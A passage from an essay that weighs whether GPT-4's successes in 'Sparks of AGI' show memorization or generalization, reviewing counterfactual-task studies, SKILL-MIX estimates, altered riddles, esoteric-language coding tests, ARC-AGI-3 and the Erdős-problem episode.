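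The methods are also hard to apply to a newly invented task. A date split needs many comparable problems from both sides of the cutoff, and there was only one missing-horn test. MELD needs a published text to cut in half. A researcher could have given GPT-4 the first half of the code for the rubber duck with a unicorn's horn. A near-perfect continuation would have shown that the code was in the training data, but not that GPT-4 used it to draw its unicorn. A failed continuation would have been only weak evidence that the code wasn't in the training data.

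Research on memorization gives the claim in "Sparks of AGI" some support. The studies that Fu and colleagues review suggest that a model usually has to see a text repeatedly before it can reproduce it word for word, so GPT-4 is less likely to have copied an entire drawing from one obscure web page. But the work on reworded questions weakens the claim, because it shows that similar material in the training data can help a model a great deal without being found by the standard detectors.

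## Does success on a new task show more than memorization?

Suppose that every task in "Sparks of AGI" was new to GPT-4. According to the second premise, its successes then could not have come from memorization. This is true of word-for-word copying, but a model can succeed without either copying an answer or reasoning in a general way. A pupil who has practised hundreds of sums can add two numbers she has never seen together. She isn't reciting an answer, but she may have learned a routine that only works in the usual setting. One way to find out is to change a rule and see whether she can still get the right answer.

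### Changing one rule

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and three other models on counterfactual variants of 11 familiar tasks, each with one rule changed. In base-9 addition, for example, a column carries at nine instead of ten. The sum 27 + 35 is 62 in base 10 but 63 in base 9, because 7 + 5 makes one nine with three left over. The team used 1,000 two-digit sums for each base and chose the base-9 sums so that the base-10 answer would always be wrong.

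These are some of GPT-4's scores when the prompt did not ask it to reason step by step:

| Task | Usual rule | Changed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | 100% in base 10 | 23.4% in base 9 |
| Write a Python function | 82.5% counting list positions from 0 | 40.5% counting from 1 |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | 73.8% | 50.0% with knights and bishops swapped |
| Complete a set in the card game SET | 100% | 21.0% with one rule inverted |
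| Draw an object in code | 82% upright | 57% upside down |

The chess result is the clearest problem for the second premise. A program generated the openings at random, so many of them were probably absent from the game records in GPT-4's training data, yet GPT-4 did fairly well. When the knights and bishops swapped starting squares, it did no better than chance, although it could say where those pieces started. Its skill with unseen openings seems to have depended on the usual starting position.

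The addition results are more mixed. A score of 23.4% is poor but far better than guessing, and GPT-4 could not have reached it by reciting base-10 answers. It did better in base 8 (82.3%) and base 16 (63.0%), which programmers use often, than in base 9 or base 11 (38.4%), which are closer to base 10 but rarer. How often a base appeared in training therefore seems to have mattered more than how close it was to base 10.

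Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its score on base-9 addition to 38.6%. Adding one worked example raised it to 48.1%, and 16 examples raised it to 88.4%. Sixteen examples can't supply the answers to 1,000 other sums, so GPT-4 must have been able to apply the method after seeing it used. Its score was still below the 99.9% it reached in base 10.

### The unicorn upside down

The drawing task is the closest to the experiments in "Sparks of AGI". Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to draw 100 everyday objects and animals in Processing, a programming language for graphics. They then asked for the same objects upside down or rotated, and told GPT-4 not to use the built-in commands for turning a finished picture. Human annotators accepted 82% of the upright drawings, 57% of the upside-down ones, 59% of those rotated by 90 degrees and 53% of those rotated by 180 degrees.

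Misunderstood instructions could explain part of the drop, but not most of the failures. To check whether GPT-4 understood the instructions, the team also asked for a line at the top of the picture, which should have moved with the object. GPT-4 placed the line correctly in 99% of the upside-down drawings but only 55% of the 90-degree ones. When asked to reason step by step, it placed the line correctly 87% of the time at 90 degrees, yet the share of acceptable drawings fell to 47%.

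The drop was much larger for objects with a right way up, such as a house, than for objects that look fine at any angle. GPT-4 apparently often drew the object in its usual position instead of turning it. The problem with the unicorn was different. Wu and colleagues give it as an example of an object that GPT-4 had trouble drawing recognizably once it had to be turned.

This counts against Bubeck's larger claim that GPT-4 "really understands what is a unicorn", though it doesn't contradict the missing-horn experiment, in which GPT-4 only had to add one part. Someone who understood what a unicorn was and could draw one in code should also be able to draw a crude one upside down, given enough time.

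### Does a lower score show memorization?

Wu and colleagues warn that their results could overestimate or underestimate GPT-4's ability. They may underestimate it because a changed task can be harder in itself. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and a musician asked for a note from a tune in an unusual key may recall it in the usual key and then have to convert it. People might also do worse on these variants if they had to answer quickly.

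The results may also overestimate how well GPT-4 handles unfamiliar conditions. Base-9 sums and rotated drawings exist online, so the gap could be wider for conditions absent from the training data. Some variants also allow a shortcut, such as translating the problem into its familiar form and solving that.

The team found that GPT-4 usually did better on variants of the problems it was already good at, which suggests that some of its ability carried over. They conclude that reasoning and reciting are "not a dichotomy" and can coexist.

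*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024) goes further in GPT-4's defence. Taylor Webb had called GPT-4's exam scores uninformative, but he and his coauthors had also reported that language models could solve new analogy problems. Two groups of critics, one including Melanie Mitchell, replied that the models did much worse when the alphabet was shuffled. One shuffled alphabet contains the sequence k w b f z t and, elsewhere, v g m. If "q a h v" becomes "q a h m" in this alphabet, the last letter has moved two places forward, so "k w b f" becomes "k w b t".

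Webb's team suspected that GPT-4 had trouble with counting positions in the list rather than with the analogy itself. They tested a version that could write and run code. It solved 70 of 120 problems, about as well as people did, while GPT-4 without code did significantly worse. Nobody told it to use code for counting. To rule out contamination, the team also tried a new shuffled alphabet, and the scores hardly changed.

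This is a good reason not to treat every failure on a counterfactual variant as a sign of memorization. But the comparison is flawed because the team told the version without code to give only its answer, while the version with code usually worked through the problem at length. Some of the improvement may have come from that extra reasoning. Trouble with counting also doesn't obviously explain an unrecognizable unicorn.

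### Answers that sound likely

Familiarity can also matter when the rule stays the same. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on rot-13, a code that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. People use it online to hide spoilers. You decode a message by shifting every letter back 13 places, whether or not the result is a sensible sentence.

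GPT-4 decoded 51% of shift-cipher messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was a jumble of words. Its wrong answers were often more plausible than the right ones. For example, with a 12-place shift, which is rare online, it decoded a sentence about something not being planned from the beginning as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

GPT-4 can't have been looking up whole sentences in this case, because the made-up sentence was not the encoded one. It also wasn't applying the rule reliably. It is better described as combining partial decoding with guessing which words were likely. This combination can produce correct answers to new questions, so a correct answer doesn't show that GPT-4 followed the rule.

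McCoy and colleagues do not claim that language models can't do these tasks, only that they find improbable cases harder. A follow-up on the same kind of code, *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), found signs of three processes at once in GPT-4's step-by-step answers:

- It did better when the answer was probable text.
- It generally did worse with larger shifts, as you would expect if it were working through more steps and sometimes slipping.
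- It did unusually well at a shift of 13, the most common one online, even though that shift should take the most steps.

In a version of the task that used numbers, GPT-4 showed that it had the basic abilities needed to decode these messages almost perfectly. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1, a later model trained to reason, did much better than GPT-4 but, like GPT-4, was more accurate when the answer was probable text.

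### Estimating how many answers are new

The studies described so far changed a familiar task and checked whether performance dropped. In *SKILL-MIX*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) instead tried to estimate how likely it was that GPT-4's successful answers had no match in the training data. Their test combines a topic, such as sewing or duelling, with a set of language skills, such as metaphor, a red herring or a particular form of logical argument. The model has to write a few sentences on the topic that use all the skills. Each skill has an entry or listing in Wikipedia, so the individual skills are familiar, but there are so many combinations that most should be new.

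For five skills, the calculation uses these upper estimates:

- The average skill appears in a proportion 0.0144 of short passages.
- The average topic appears in a proportion 0.0022.
- The training data contains 5 × 10¹⁰ sentences, which sets the number of passages.

If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of passages that contain a given combination is:

0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 5 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 0.07

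So at most about 7 in every 100 combinations should have a match in the training data. GPT-4 got full marks on about 12 in 100. Even if it succeeded on every combination with a match, about 5 of those 12 successes would have been on combinations without one.

Yu's team required more than a third of the correct answers to be new, so less than two thirds could have a match. For 0.07 to be less than two thirds of the success rate, the success rate has to be more than 3/2 × 0.07, or about 0.105. GPT-4's 0.12 only just passes. If the team had required half the correct answers to be new, the threshold would have been 0.14 and GPT-4 would have failed.

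The calculation assumes that the skills occur independently, but a passage with one rhetorical device is plausibly more likely to contain another, and the team checked independence only for pairs of skills. It also assumes that RedPajama, a public collection of text, resembles GPT-4's secret training data. If OpenAI had used ten times as much text of the same kind, the expected number of matches would rise to about 0.7 and the argument from five skills would fail.

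The evidence against memorization is much stronger with six skills. The expected number of matches falls to 0.001, but GPT-4 succeeded on 8 combinations in 100. Ten times as much training data would only raise the estimate to 0.01, so most of the successes would still be new. To account for all the successes, correlations between skills would have to make matches about 80 times more common.

The scores also have weaknesses. GPT-4 graded its own answers, though the researchers spot-checked them, and only the best of its three attempts at each combination counted. The team tested 100 combinations for each number of skills and then left out those with common skills, so the 0.12 comes from at most 12 successes and the 0.08 from at most eight.

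A new combination could also be a small change to an old passage. By the same arithmetic, the training data would contain around five passages on the right topic with any given four of the five skills. A model could in principle add the fifth skill to one of these. This is harder with six skills, because there would usually be no passage with even five of them.

Even so, Yu and colleagues offer better evidence about GPT-4 than the rhyming proof or the stacked eggs. They showed how they estimated the chance of a match in the training data, so others can dispute the numbers, whereas Bubeck mostly relied on his sense of what people would post online. Their result supports only the modest conclusion that GPT-4 did more than memorize when combining familiar ways of writing.

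### Altered tasks and newer models

Newer models still make mistakes on altered tasks. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 30 well-known riddles and on versions without the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The trick is that Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so the days add up without a trick.

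The models got 84.9% of the real riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones. The 100 people who took part got 50.5% of the real riddles right and 80.5% of the altered ones. Some models could complete many of the real riddles nearly word for word when given the first 40% of each. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

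The models ran without their extended reasoning modes, so the scores understate what the models could do. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score dropped the least. The altered riddles also end with the question of how this is possible, which suggests a trick even when there isn't one.

Two 2025 papers found models answering altered classic puzzles as if they were the originals. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, the best of 11 models were nearly perfect on 25 original puzzles but did much worse on 149 variants. Prompts that encouraged careful thinking narrowed the gap without closing it. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* used puzzles that a small change had made trivial. The models could solve these trivial problems, and all did better when the setting and wording were different, but the familiar wording led them to give the original puzzle's answer.

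Other studies vary the material more widely. In *MatheMagic* (2025), models given new rules for arithmetic often reverted to the ordinary ones. In *Beyond Math* (2024), Jiang and Ferraro replaced the names of characters in well-known stories, and three models' accuracy fell by up to 45.2%, though the change made almost no difference to people. In *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026), GPT-5.4 Mini could look up altered facts in a database just as well as it could the original ones, but on questions that needed longer reasoning its score fell from 77% to 58%, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's fell only from 95% to 89%.

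In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave models 80 programming problems, all of which the best models could solve in Python. The models had to solve them in deliberately awkward languages such as Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. Even with the language's documentation and five attempts, no model solved more than about 11% of the problems in any of these languages. Sharma and Chopra take this as a failure to generalize beyond familiar languages.

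In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026), GPT-5.4 solved all 80 problems in three unfamiliar languages and 79 in a fourth once it could edit files and run programs freely. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved 65 in one language and no more than six in each of the others. In the languages Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest models often wrote a Python program to generate the code.

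Wu's team worried about this kind of shortcut because it turns a new problem into a familiar one. But it would be odd to call it memorization, since a human programmer who did the same would look resourceful. The earlier failures therefore show that familiarity helped the models a great deal, but not that the models couldn't handle anything unfamiliar.

### Keeping the test hidden

A researcher can get a stronger guarantee of novelty by keeping the test secret. The ARC Prize Foundation did this with ARC-AGI-3, which it launched in March 2026. The test puts a model in small game-like environments without explaining the rules, so the model has to work out what to do by experimenting. *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reports that people could solve all the environments.

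A model can't have memorized solutions to environments it has never encountered, and succeeding in them takes a series of actions that depend on what happens along the way.

Secrecy protects a test's particular environments, but once the test is well known, companies can still train on public examples or build similar games of their own. A high score then shows that a model generalizes to new games of that type. This is more than memorization, but it may be less than the same score would have shown when the test was new.

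### Solving an unsolved problem

Choosing a problem that nobody has solved also rules out memorization, because the training data can't contain an answer that doesn't exist. But it is hard to be sure that nobody has solved a problem. In October 2025, Bubeck posted that researchers had solved ten Erdős problems with help from GPT-5, when the model had actually found solutions that were already published.

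The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open questions, which Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. Bubeck, who had by then moved from Microsoft to OpenAI, posted that two researchers had found solutions to ten of these problems with GPT-5's help. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, went further and announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems. Bloom objected that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions he had missed. Bubeck apologized for the confusion and said that the solutions all came from the literature, but he still thought the search was valuable because such papers are hard to find.

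This was not memorization, since GPT-5 had searched for the papers. But it shows that it is unreliable to infer that something doesn't exist because an expert doesn't know about it. Bubeck had made a similar inference about the TikZ unicorn.

Famous conjectures are safer tests, because mathematicians would be very unlikely to overlook a published proof of one. If a model helps to prove such a conjecture for the first time, it can't have copied the proof, even if it relied heavily on existing mathematics and on guidance from its human collaborators.

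Hidden tests and unsolved problems can therefore give good evidence about the models researchers test with them. But ARC-AGI-3 came out three years after "Sparks of AGI", and a later model's success on it or proof of an unsolved problem can't show how GPT-4 drew a unicorn in 2022.
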